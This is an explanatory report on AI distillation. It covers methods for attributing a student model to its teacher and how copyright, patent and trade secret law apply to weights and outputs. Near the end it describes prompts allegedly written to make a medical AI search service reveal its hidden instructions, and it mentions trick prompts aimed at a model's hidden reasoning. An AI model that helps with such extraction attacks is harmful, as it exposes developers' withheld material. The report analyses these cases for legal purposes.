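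In a dispute, though, the real teacher may not be on the list, so the method must be able to return "none of these". Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for this and repeated the trial. With this threshold, the method identified the teacher of 13 of the 19 students. When they removed the real teacher from the list, the method named no model if they had set the threshold using other students of that teacher, but it wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases if they had set it without that teacher.

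The method also depends on the teacher model's reasoning, which the owner of a closed model may not want to release. When Rawat and colleagues used R1's final answers without its reasoning, accuracy on the seven public models fell to zero. The investigator needs the student model's probabilities and a suitable earlier version of it too, and outsiders often have neither.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only text. SCOUT counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, discards those that all the candidate teachers use about equally, and builds a profile of each candidate. It then tests whether the student is closer to one profile than the other candidates usually are, so that it doesn't identify a model as the teacher just because that model's style is average.

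Jang and colleagues compared SCOUT with other methods on 19 student models trained on mathematics and 19 trained on conversation. The false accusations in the table come from runs in which the list of candidate teachers did not include the real one.

| Method | Teacher found, maths | Teacher found, conversation | False accusations, maths | False accusations, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
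| DistillDetect | 11 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Grammar classifier from 2025 | 14 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Mistral model as judge | 15 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 6 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Solar model as judge | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

DistillDetect's false accusations rose to 10 of 19 and 12 of 19 for teachers not used to set the threshold, while SCOUT still produced none.

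SCOUT also worked on some models that had been trained further. It identified R1 as the teacher of twelve public models that other groups had built from two of R1's students, and correctly ruled out R1 as the teacher of the two models from which those students had started. But twelve models from two parents are much weaker evidence than twelve unrelated ones. Accuracy fell sharply when Jang and colleagues added close relatives of the teacher to the list of candidates, so the method might identify the right family but the wrong model. Some further training also erased the signal. Jang and colleagues warn that neither a match nor the absence of one is conclusive.

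Rewriting a teacher's answers before training generally weakens these signals, and Rawat and colleagues leave open whether their method would then identify the teacher, the rewriter or neither. Even a milder change, having the teacher answer in an unusual format, reduced the method's accuracy from 100% to 50%, though adding examples of the student's own writing raised it to 75%.

### When the models themselves are related

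Rawat and colleagues also tried their method on three models whose teachers are unknown. The best match for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was DeepSeek-R1. The release dates are consistent with this, since R1 came out between QwQ's preview and its final version.

For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also showed a trace of o1's unusually frequent use of special characters. Either deliberate distillation or accidental exposure through web data could explain this result, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that accidental exposure is possible.

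The third model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Its closest matches were R1 and the QwQ preview. This could mean that OpenAI distilled its Chinese competitors' models, but the same pattern could appear if R1, QwQ and GPT-OSS had all learned from o1. The only earlier OpenAI model available for comparison was GPT-2 XL, which Rawat and colleagues consider too old to be reliable. They call all three results preliminary. One of the researchers works for OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, so a neutral group should repeat the tests before anyone uses them as evidence against DeepSeek.

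### Similar style and mistaken names

People often accuse a company of distillation because its model sounds like Claude, or answers "I am Claude" when a user asks its name. This is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence. The web has many conversations with well-known chatbots, and a model trained on those conversations can learn the chatbots' phrases and names. Two companies' models may also sound alike because the companies bought examples from the same supplier, used the same public dataset, or hired workers who relied on the same chatbot.

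Suppose 60% of models deliberately trained on Claude's answers sometimes call themselves Claude, and 20% of other models do too. An investigator who initially put the chance of deliberate distillation at 5% should raise it to only about 14% after a model calls itself Claude. A model giving its correct name is even weaker evidence that it wasn't distilled, since a developer can easily train it to do so.

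### Answers bought from someone else

Suppose the owner of a popular app that runs on Alder's model sells the users' conversations to a data broker, and Birch buys them. Alder's logs show only the app's normal traffic. There are no false names, no sudden rush of requests and no account to close. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks.

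If Alder watermarked every answer, the watermark would reach Birch, but a mark given only to suspicious accounts would not. The tests by Sander and colleagues can work without identifying an account. However, a positive result would not show whether Birch had bought the conversations in good faith, paid the broker to collect them, or found them on the web. Only Birch or the broker is likely to have records that show this.

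### What discovery can add

In a US lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. The most useful evidence would be Birch's training data. Chatbots vary their wording even when answering the same question twice, so long answers rarely match by accident. If 50,000 long answers in Birch's files match Alder's logs word for word, no statistical test is needed to show that they were copied. If Birch rewrote the answers before training, the originals or the programs that rewrote them may still be on its servers. The court would also need evidence that Birch trained its model on the files, and Birch's training logs should contain it.

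Purchase records can identify a broker or a reseller of accounts. Staff messages may show whether Birch asked where the data came from and whether anyone knew that Alder's terms forbade its use.

Alder needs a plausible claim, not just a suspicion, before it can demand all this. Logs linking Birch to the queries, together with a positive watermark test, would probably be enough. A match from SCOUT would help but might not be enough by itself. Alder also has to disclose its own records. Birch's experts will want the logs and the watermark key, and its lawyers may ask which rivals' outputs Alder trained on.

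The process works less well against a company in China, where the law forbids handing locally stored data to a foreign court without government approval. Evidence can also disappear, but if Birch deliberately destroyed files to keep them from the court, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to Birch.

### A public test of teacher attribution

No trial so far is large enough to show that teacher attribution is safe to rely on. SCOUT made no false accusations among 19 students, but its true false-accusation rate could still be as high as about 15%. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) notes that its watermark's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 25.89%, even though the watermark raised no false alarms on ten clean models. In a larger check with 100 keys, two keys caused all the false alarms, so testers should test the key that a developer actually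 uses rather than average over many.

To test detection methods, a neutral body such as NIST could train 600 models, half on the outputs of an undisclosed teacher model and half without a teacher. If a method flagged none of the 300 clean models, its false-positive rate would probably be below 1%. Some clean models should be hard to distinguish from distilled ones, for instance because their web data contains much AI-written text. The distilled models should include ones that had several teachers, had teachers whose reasoning was hidden, were trained on rewritten answers, or went through long further training. For some distilled models, the list of candidates should contain a close relative of the teacher but not the teacher itself. Entrants would have to fix their thresholds and keys in advance, and the organisers would publish every verdict, including each "none of these".

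This would be affordable with small models, since Rawat and colleagues trained most of their student models on about 1,000 examples each, using two graphics processors. But Kimi K3 is about 700 times the size of their largest student, so the organisers would also have to include some much larger models and check whether the error rates stayed the same.

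## Do copyright and patent law cover weights or outputs?

Suppose discovery goes well and Alder can prove exactly what Birch took. Alder still has to point to a law that forbids taking it.

US copyright probably doesn't protect weights, though no appeals court has ruled on this. It almost certainly gives developers no rights over most of their models' outputs. Patents can cover methods of training and running a model, but a distiller can usually avoid the patented methods. A developer may need a new statute to get a right against everyone who copies its weights, including people who never agreed to its licence.

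### Are weights a work with an author?

Copyright protects original works by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in the listings in its directory, however much work it had put into collecting them. Monash Lens cites the case to argue that the high cost of training does not entitle developers to copyright. Even in a creative work, copyright protects only the expression, meaning the particular way the author put something, and not the ideas, systems or methods.

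The best argument for copyright in weights is that they are a computer program. Congress defined a program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a certain result, and weights largely determine what a model does. US courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, since the 1980s, so a program need not be readable by people to qualify. Software called a compiler produces object code, just as training software produces weights. Similarly, a camera produces the image in a photograph, but the photographer is the author because of choices such as pose and lighting. Developers choose a model's design, its training texts and their proportions, and the rules for grading its answers. They could also argue that weights are a compilation, a work made by selecting and arranging existing material.

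A compiler translates what a programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the object code, but nothing a model developer writes corresponds to any particular weight. If the developer made all the same choices and trained again from a different random start, the result would be an unrelated set of numbers. In that respect the developer is more like the artist in *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), who planted a large wildflower garden, than like a photographer. An appeals court denied the artist copyright, partly because most of the garden's form came from nature.

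The compilation argument has a similar weakness. A developer's creative selection of texts may be enough for copyright in the training dataset, but the weight file doesn't contain those texts in the order or arrangement the developer chose. Weights are also valuable for what they do, and copyright doesn't protect function. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a US appeals court refused to protect a spreadsheet's menu commands because they were a method of operating the program. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* cites *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), in which the EU's Court of Justice likewise held that a program's functions, programming language and data-file formats are not protected expression.

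The case against copyright in weights is stronger than the case for it, mainly because the same human choices can produce completely different weights. But a court impressed by the amount of human judgement in modern training could still decide the other way. Alder could then stop Birch from copying its file, since even a weak copyright forbids exact copying. Copyright would help Alder much less against a student model. Hulse, Newby and colleagues point out in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that a student may have an entirely different design from its teacher, and that it is uncertain whether the student keeps any of the teacher's expression.

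Alder can own copyright in the code and documentation that its staff wrote to accompany the weights. If Birch copies those too, Alder can sue over them, but Birch can avoid the claim by writing its own.

The US Copyright Office hasn't decided whether a developer can own copyright in its model's weights. Its January 2025 report covered outputs, and a draft report that May covered training on other people's works, including whether weights can contain copies of them. A developer could force a decision by applying to register a weight file and, if the Office refused, challenging the refusal in federal court. An appeals court's ruling would bind only courts in its own region, so a national answer would have to come from the Supreme Court or from Congress, which could amend the definition of a computer program.

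### The EU database right and the UK rule on computer-generated works

EU law has a database right that doesn't require creativity. Someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting a substantial part of them.

Weights are a poor fit for this right. A database must consist of independent items that people can look up individually. An entry in a telephone directory is useful on its own, but a single weight means nothing without the others. The Court of Justice also held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that the right protects investment in finding existing data, not in creating new data, and training creates the weights. The right is limited to makers based in the EU, so Mistral could try to claim it, but OpenAI and Moonshot generally couldn't. A training dataset fits better, but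 a distiller never accesses the teacher's dataset. Only the Court of Justice could settle for the whole EU whether weights count as independent items.

Developers may have a stronger claim under UK law. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copyright can protect a literary or artistic work that a computer generates without a human author, and it lasts for 50 years. The legal author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work, which for weights would presumably be the developer.

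A developer would still have to persuade a court that weights are a literary work, a category that includes computer programs. It would also have to deal with the modern originality test, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. A work without a human author seems unlikely to pass. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the UK government favoured abolishing this protection unless respondents showed that it was beneficial. Until Parliament repeals the rule, a developer can try to rely on it, but a court would have to decide whether the rule still has any effect given the originality test.

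### Who owns a model's answers?

The leading US case on AI-generated works is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler asked the Copyright Office to register an image that he said his AI system had made on its own. The Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because US copyright requires a human author. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The Court's decision leaves the ruling in place but doesn't make it binding nationwide.

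Chatbot users contribute more than Thaler said he did, since they write prompts. But the Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report that prompts alone generally don't involve enough human contribution for copyright, as Hulse and colleagues explain. Users can own what they add, such as paragraphs they wrote that reappear in the answer, or edits they make later. A distiller's program that sends a million routine requests for worked solutions adds very little.

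If anyone owns copyright in a model's answer, it is usually the user, who supplied the creative part. OpenAI's terms also give users whatever rights OpenAI has in the output. Under US law, only the owner of a copyright, or of an exclusive right under it, can sue for infringement. This is a problem for OpenAI if it sues a company for distilling its model, because the company is the user and would own any copyright in the outputs it copied.

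Users have a stronger claim to copyright in outputs under Chinese law, but developers do not. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion and awarded it to the user, who had chosen the prompts and settings. The UK's rule on computer-generated works might make the developer the first owner of a model's answer, but the developer would lose ownership if its terms transferred the rights to the user.

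A developer could rewrite its terms to keep these rights, but business customers would object because they want to own the reports and code they pay for. A contract also can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. A developer has a better claim to text that its staff wrote and its model repeats word for word, such as the hidden instructions that some chatbots receive before each conversation, but few distillers want that text. Developers would have a general claim to outputs only if Congress extended copyright to AI-generated text and made the developer its first owner.

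### What the reverse-engineering cases allow

The comparison between distillation and reverse engineering rests on two cases, one that Accolade won against Sega and one that Connectix won against Sony. Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console, so it copied and studied the code of Sega's games to learn what a game needed to run on it, then wrote its own games. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the copying was fair use, because the temporary copies were the only way to reach functional elements that copyright doesn't protect. Connectix repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing a program that ran PlayStation games on ordinary computers. The finished program contained none of Sony's code, and in 2000 the same court allowed the copying even though the program competed with Sony's console.

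A distiller needs these fair use cases only if copyright protects some of the model's answers, because fair use is a defence to infringement. If it does, *Sony v. Connectix* helps the distiller because it permits copying during development that leaves no copy in the final product, and it shows that competing with the original doesn't automatically defeat fair use.

But Accolade and Connectix had no other way to learn what they needed. A distiller can hire people to write examples or use an open-weight model as the teacher, so its copying looks more like a way to save money. A recent ruling makes that difference more important.

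### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on training an AI system with copyrighted material. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion, and link each one to the relevant passage.

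Ross hired a company to produce about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions graded by how well they answered it. The writers took thousands of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, and the passages they graded "great" were mostly the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross's search engine learned from these memos which passages suit which questions. It showed users only text from public court opinions, never the headnotes.

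In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the judges held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the judges focused on the product's purpose rather than the training step. Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". The judges distinguished *Sega* because Ross could have written its questions from roughly ten million free court opinions. Ross used headnotes because they were quicker, and the court said that ease, unlike necessity, doesn't justify copying.

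Like Ross, a distiller trains a competing product on a rival's text and doesn't show that text to its customers. Ross's conduct also resembles the use of the fake accounts. Brinsa describes a footnote in which the judges say that Ross tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login and that its staff hid whom they worked for. The judges said this counted against Ross if good faith still matters to fair use.

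Alder still can't use the ruling against Birch unless it holds a copyright that Birch could have infringed. People wrote Westlaw's headnotes, whereas Alder's model generated the answers that Birch collected. The ruling is more useful to authors who sue AI developers, especially if they can show that a model competes with their work. Madigan (2026) takes that view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. But Ross's system produced no text of its own, and the judges stressed that it wasn't generative AI. A court could find that a chatbot that generates new text has a sufficiently different purpose.

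The ruling may also change. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first refused to decide fair use without a trial, then changed his mind, as Sag recounts in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appeal judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if there are only a few ways to express an idea. There may be only a few ways to state a legal rule briefly and accurately. Ross has asked all the Third Circuit's judges to rehear the appeal, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. For now the ruling binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court could settle how fair use applies to training a competitor,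 but developers couldn't benefit without a statute giving them copyright in outputs.

### Do weights contain copies of other people's works?

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about this within days of each other.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to requests as simple as asking for a refrain. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The judges concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) translates the phrase. According to another firm, CMS, they considered it irrelevant that the model held the lyrics only as probability values spread over many parameters. Meese's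 *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that Germany's exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to assemble training data but not the training of the model itself.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected that argument because the weights contained patterns learned from Getty's photographs but didn't contain or reproduce the photographs themselves, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

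The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges had seen the model produce particular lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of the works. Both findings can be true, because a model can memorise one famous song and retain only general patterns from millions of photographs. The courts still seem to disagree about how directly weights must represent a work to count as a copy of it.

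Higher courts could still overturn either ruling. The Munich judgment wasn't final, and IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, described an appeal by OpenAI as very likely. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. That court can settle the point for England and Wales unless the Supreme Court takes the case. The Court of Justice would have to settle it for the EU as a whole.

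The Munich reasoning treats weights as something that can hold a copyrighted work, but it gives AI developers no claim of their own, because the copyright in a memorised lyric belongs to the songwriter. If Alder's weights contain a thousand lyrics, the songwriters may have claims against Alder, and against Birch if it copies the file. In the United States, Alder may even lose a claim, because a new work gets no copyright in any part that uses someone else's material unlawfully.

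A developer could, however, plant its own text in the weights. Suppose Alder's staff wrote some short stories and trained the model until it could recite them, much as in the KinGuard fingerprint. On the Munich reasoning, Alder would own a work fixed in the weights, and anyone who copied the weights would copy that work. Alder could then offer its open-weight licence as permission to copy the stories, and enforce the conditions against people who never agreed to a contract. The idea is untested, and US courts in particular might reject it as an attempt to use a few pages of fiction to control a file that copyright doesn't otherwise protect. Planting stories also wouldn't stop distillation unless the student model memorised them too.

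### What patents can cover

Patents can protect how something works, which copyright does not. A developer can't patent weights, since a list of numbers is not a machine or a process, but it can seek patents on a new model design, a more efficient way of training, or a faster way of serving answers to customers. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), however, a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied standard machine learning to a new kind of data, because they did not improve the technology.

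A valid patent is a powerful right. It lasts 20 years from the filing date and applies even to people who never saw the owner's work. Courts also often order infringers to stop. Hulse and colleagues cite a study in which courts granted a permanent injunction in about four in five patent cases between competitors that ended in a verdict of infringement.

To use weights copied from Alder, Birch would have to run a model with Alder's design, which might infringe a patent on that design. Patents give less protection to open weights because many open-weight developers use the Apache 2.0 licence, which expressly grants users a licence to the contributors' patents that cover the work.

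A distiller sees only the teacher's answers and has more freedom to choose its own design, training method and servers. Google's patent on distillation, for example, granted in 2019, covers training a student to match a teacher's softened probabilities. Someone who trains on ordinary written answers probably isn't using that method.

Hulse and colleagues suggest patenting a whole process, in which a new and inventive teacher model generates outputs and someone trains a student model on them. But if Birch distils Alder's model, Alder's servers run the teacher and Birch trains the student. US courts generally find infringement of a process patent only if one party carries out every step or is responsible for the others who do. Birch would argue that it performed only the last step. Alder could try to patent just that step, but training one model on another's answers is an old idea, so the patent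 would have to be limited to a particular method, and Birch could use a different one.

A US patent also doesn't cover training that takes place in China. US law does forbid importing a product that someone made abroad with a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) a federal appeals court held that this ban covers physical goods, not information. Weights that Americans download from a Chinese website probably count as information. Congress could extend the ban to weights, or the same court could decide that a model file is a product.

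A patent applicant must also disclose the invention publicly in enough detail for other experts to reproduce it, so a developer might have to publish the techniques that its rivals hope to infer from its model. Infringement is hard to detect because training happens in private. Hulse and colleagues propose that patents could cover student models carrying a particular watermark from the teacher. That could help prove infringement, but the owner would need a patent for each marking technique worth protecting, and a distiller that removed the mark might no longer infringe.

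### A new right on the model of chip layouts

In 1984 Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act to address a similar problem with computer chips. Companies spent heavily on the layout of a chip's circuits, but competitors could copy a finished chip cheaply, and layouts were too functional for ordinary copyright. The Act created a separate, limited right in layouts. The table shows how a right in weights might follow the Act.

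| Feature | Chip layouts | A similar right in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Within two years of first commercial use | Soon after release, with a hash and a fingerprint |
| Term | Ten years | Perhaps two or three years |
| What the owner can stop | Copying the layout, and importing or selling chips that contain it | Copying the weights, and hosting or selling models built from them |
| Independent creation | Allowed | Allowed |
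| Reverse engineering | Allowed, if the result is an original layout | Allowed, if the result is a model with its own weights |

Ten years would be far too long for weights, since even two years would outlast most of a model's commercial lead.

Such a right would close the main gap in open-weight licences, because Alder could sue Birch without showing that Birch had agreed to anything. The independence test could provide much of the evidence. Congress would also have to decide whether further training can ever free a model from the original developer's rights. Composer 2 started from Kimi's weights but was then trained a great deal further. Moonshot would keep its rights under a rule based on descent, but a rule based on how much the weights had changed would encourage developers to change them just enough to avoid liability.

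The Act's exception for reverse engineering did not protect AMD in *Brooktree v. AMD* (1992). AMD produced extensive records of its own design work, but a jury found that it had copied part of Brooktree's layout, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. A distiller that starts from random weights would qualify much more easily, because it never has the teacher's weights to copy. A right modelled on chip law would therefore allow distillation, the practice that Anthropic and the US agencies complain about most.

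Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Framework of AI Distillation*, goes further and proposes a compulsory licence for distillation. A company that distilled a model to make a direct substitute would pay the developer a royalty for about one to three years, and could then use the distilled model without paying. Guan would also ban distillation by "improper means", including breach. If that includes breach of contract, developers could avoid the compulsory licence by forbidding distillation in their terms, as they already do. A statute would have to make clear that the licence overrides those terms.

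Congress would also need to decide whether to protect foreign models. Under the chip law, foreign companies' rights at first depended largely on whether their countries protected American layouts. The same approach to weights would give Moonshot and Alibaba rights against American companies if China gave equivalent rights to American developers. Since Chinese models are popular with American businesses, many of the first licence fees might go to China.

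## Do trade secret and computer-access law reach extraction?

Copyright and patents give Alder little protection against Birch, but trade secret law does not require a human author or a new invention. It protects valuable information that the owner keeps secret, and the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers.

US trade secret and computer-access law plainly covers someone who copies a closed model's weight file. It probably doesn't cover a customer who learns from the model's ordinary answers. No court has decided whether it covers a company that collects millions of answers through false accounts. The better claim against such a company may be that it had no right to use the developer's computers.

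### What the owner has to prove

Trade secret owners can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or similar state laws. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes much of the same conduct a crime. According to Gatto and Walter's *Can You Keep (an AI) Secret?*, the owner must show that the information is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily discover it, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. A company misappropriates a secret if it acquires it by improper means, or if it discloses or uses it without permission and had reason to know that someone had obtained it improperly.

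The federal statute's list of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering isn't improper, so a company may buy a rival's product, work out how it works and use what it learns. But the official comments on the states' uniform act assume that the company got the product "by a fair and honest means", as Gatto and Walter note. A distiller that used thousands of fake customer accounts would have difficulty showing that it did so.

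### An employee copies the weight file

Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, says that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the definition of a trade secret. Alder should be able to show who had access to the file, what confidentiality agreements those people had signed, and how it monitored downloads. The law requires reasonable precautions, not perfect ones, so a successful theft doesn't prove that Alder was careless. Published weights aren't secret, so their unlicensed reuse can't support a trade secret claim.

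The nearest precedent is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material and uploaded them to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that he pasted the contents into Apple's Notes app and saved them as PDFs. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

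Ding took details of Google's AI chips and of the software that joins thousands of them into one system for training models. The charges didn't concern weights, but prosecutors would have to prove the same elements against someone who copied a weight file.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires a link to a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the trade secret convictions. According to Courthouse News, he had ruled before the trial that prosecutors didn't have to show that a foreign government had sponsored the theft, but did have to show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit China's government.

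Ding had applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and written that he would help China catch up in computing power, but Chhabria found the evidence of economic espionage insufficient. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing at trial had tied Ding's Chinese colleagues to the government. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing.

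The August ruling would make it hard to charge a distiller with economic espionage. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that China's government was probably aware of the mass distillation campaigns, but prosecutors would need evidence of what the distiller knew or intended. A charge of ordinary theft avoids that problem, though it still requires a trade secret.

### A customer learns from ordinary answers

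Now suppose Birch opens an account in its own name, pays for a few thousand answers and trains a small model on them. Under Gatto and Walter's rule of thumb, what a product shows its users isn't a trade secret, but what stays "under the hood" may be. Birch has seen only what Alder sells to everyone, and studying how a product responds is a standard form of reverse engineering.

Alder's terms forbid this use, but courts differ on whether breaking such terms makes reverse engineering improper. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a company downloaded a trial version of a rival's software and reverse-engineered it, although the licence forbade this. A federal judge in California held that this could be a breach of contract but not trade secret misappropriation. In *C3.ai v. Cummins* (2024), a Delaware court let a trade secret claim go ahead against a customer that had allegedly reverse-engineered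 AI software supplied under a subscription agreement. The court decided only that the claim was plausible. Tishler considers the effect of AI developers' terms an open question.

A promise of secrecy would help Alder more than a promise not to build a rival. But a developer that lets its customers publish the model's answers can hardly claim they had a duty to keep those answers secret.

### Collecting millions of answers through false accounts

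The closest US case on mass querying is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife maintained a database of life insurance rates and offered the public free quotes from it on a website. Its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, or about 124 a second.

In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that no single quote was a trade secret. But it held that using a bot to take more quotes than anyone could collect by hand might be improper, just as it can be improper to photograph a secret from the air. The comparison comes from a 1970 case about aerial photographs of a chemical plant that DuPont was still building. In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit ruled that Compulife's database could be a trade secret and that the competitors had misappropriated it, as Gatto and Walter recount.

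Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. Alder sells individual answers, but it has never agreed to hand over enough of them to reproduce what its model can do. Alder also has a stronger argument about improper means than Compulife had, because Birch lied about who it was and the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. Alder's usage limits and account bans help show that it took reasonable precautions.

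Sokhansanj thinks the analogy fails because Compulife had a proprietary database to protect. A large enough collection of quotes reproduces much of the database behind them, but even 16 million answers from a model don't contain its weights. Alder would therefore need to say exactly what secret Birch had obtained. Alder can't claim the model's skill at fixing software bugs as the secret, because it advertises that skill to customers.

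The point about bots is also weaker for AI models. Compulife's website was for people looking for insurance, whereas AI developers sell access to customers whose software sends requests automatically. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February complaint averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and an ordinary business customer might send that many in an hour. A court would therefore have to rely on the false names rather than the volume, but lying to obtain information that isn't secret doesn't make it a trade secret.

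For ordinary answers, the objections seem stronger than the analogy. Alder has a better case if Birch used trick prompts to obtain material that customers never see, such as the model's full hidden reasoning, because Alder could then point to specific text it had deliberately withheld. The Eleventh Circuit's rulings also bind federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, while OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California.

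Alder might not have to prove that Birch trained a model on the answers, because acquiring a secret by improper means is enough for liability. But Alder's losses would depend largely on what Birch did with the answers. Tishler expects some defendants to say that they used a rival's model only to check their own. Such checking can produce logs very similar to those from collecting training data. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* contrasts this difficulty with disputes over physical products, where a copied design may be visible in what the defendant sells.

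### OpenEvidence's hidden instructions

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search service for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* calls the case groundbreaking. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had written prompts that made the search service reveal its developers' hidden instructions, which OpenEvidence claimed as trade secrets.

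This is a better trade secret theory than one based on ordinary answers, because OpenEvidence could identify the exact text and say it never meant to show it to anyone. Pathway would naturally reply that it only asked questions. If a few typed sentences can reveal a secret, a court may also doubt that the owner took reasonable steps to protect it. Gatto and Walter compare a model without safeguards to confidential papers in an unlocked public room.

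The case seems to have settled before the court reached the merits. Sokhansanj describes a recent trade secret suit over such prompts that ended this way, apparently the same one.

### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets by hiring its engineers. By 2026 the case had narrowed to Xuechen Li, an engineer who gave a presentation about his work on xAI's Grok 4 model while OpenAI was recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February but let xAI try again. In June she dismissed it for good in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*.

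Lin found no facts to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged Li to reveal secrets or knew that he had. The first page of his slides was marked "confidential", but xAI didn't allege that he had shown them. Even if he had, the interviewers could have thought the word referred to his promise to keep the recruitment private. Lin also held that a company doesn't acquire a secret just by receiving it, but has to do something to get it. And xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI went on to use or disclose what Li told it.

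Passive receipt would be a weak defence for Birch, which sent the queries itself, but it could help a downstream company. Tishler asks what happens to a start-up that builds on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled a closed one. The start-up may have had no reason to know about any secret when it downloaded the file.

Lin's order is also a warning to developers not to sue before they have evidence. xAI asked her to pause the case for six months so that it could get evidence from other litigation, and she refused. In July OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, which a court can award if the claim was made in bad faith. xAI has appealed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

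Apple sued OpenAI the same month with much more specific allegations. According to Beck Reed Riden, Apple alleges that a former engineer kept his work laptop, used a bug to reach its network after he had left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. These are only allegations, but they describe active taking. An AI developer with detailed query logs could plead the acquisition just as specifically, though the logs wouldn't be evidence that the answers were secret.

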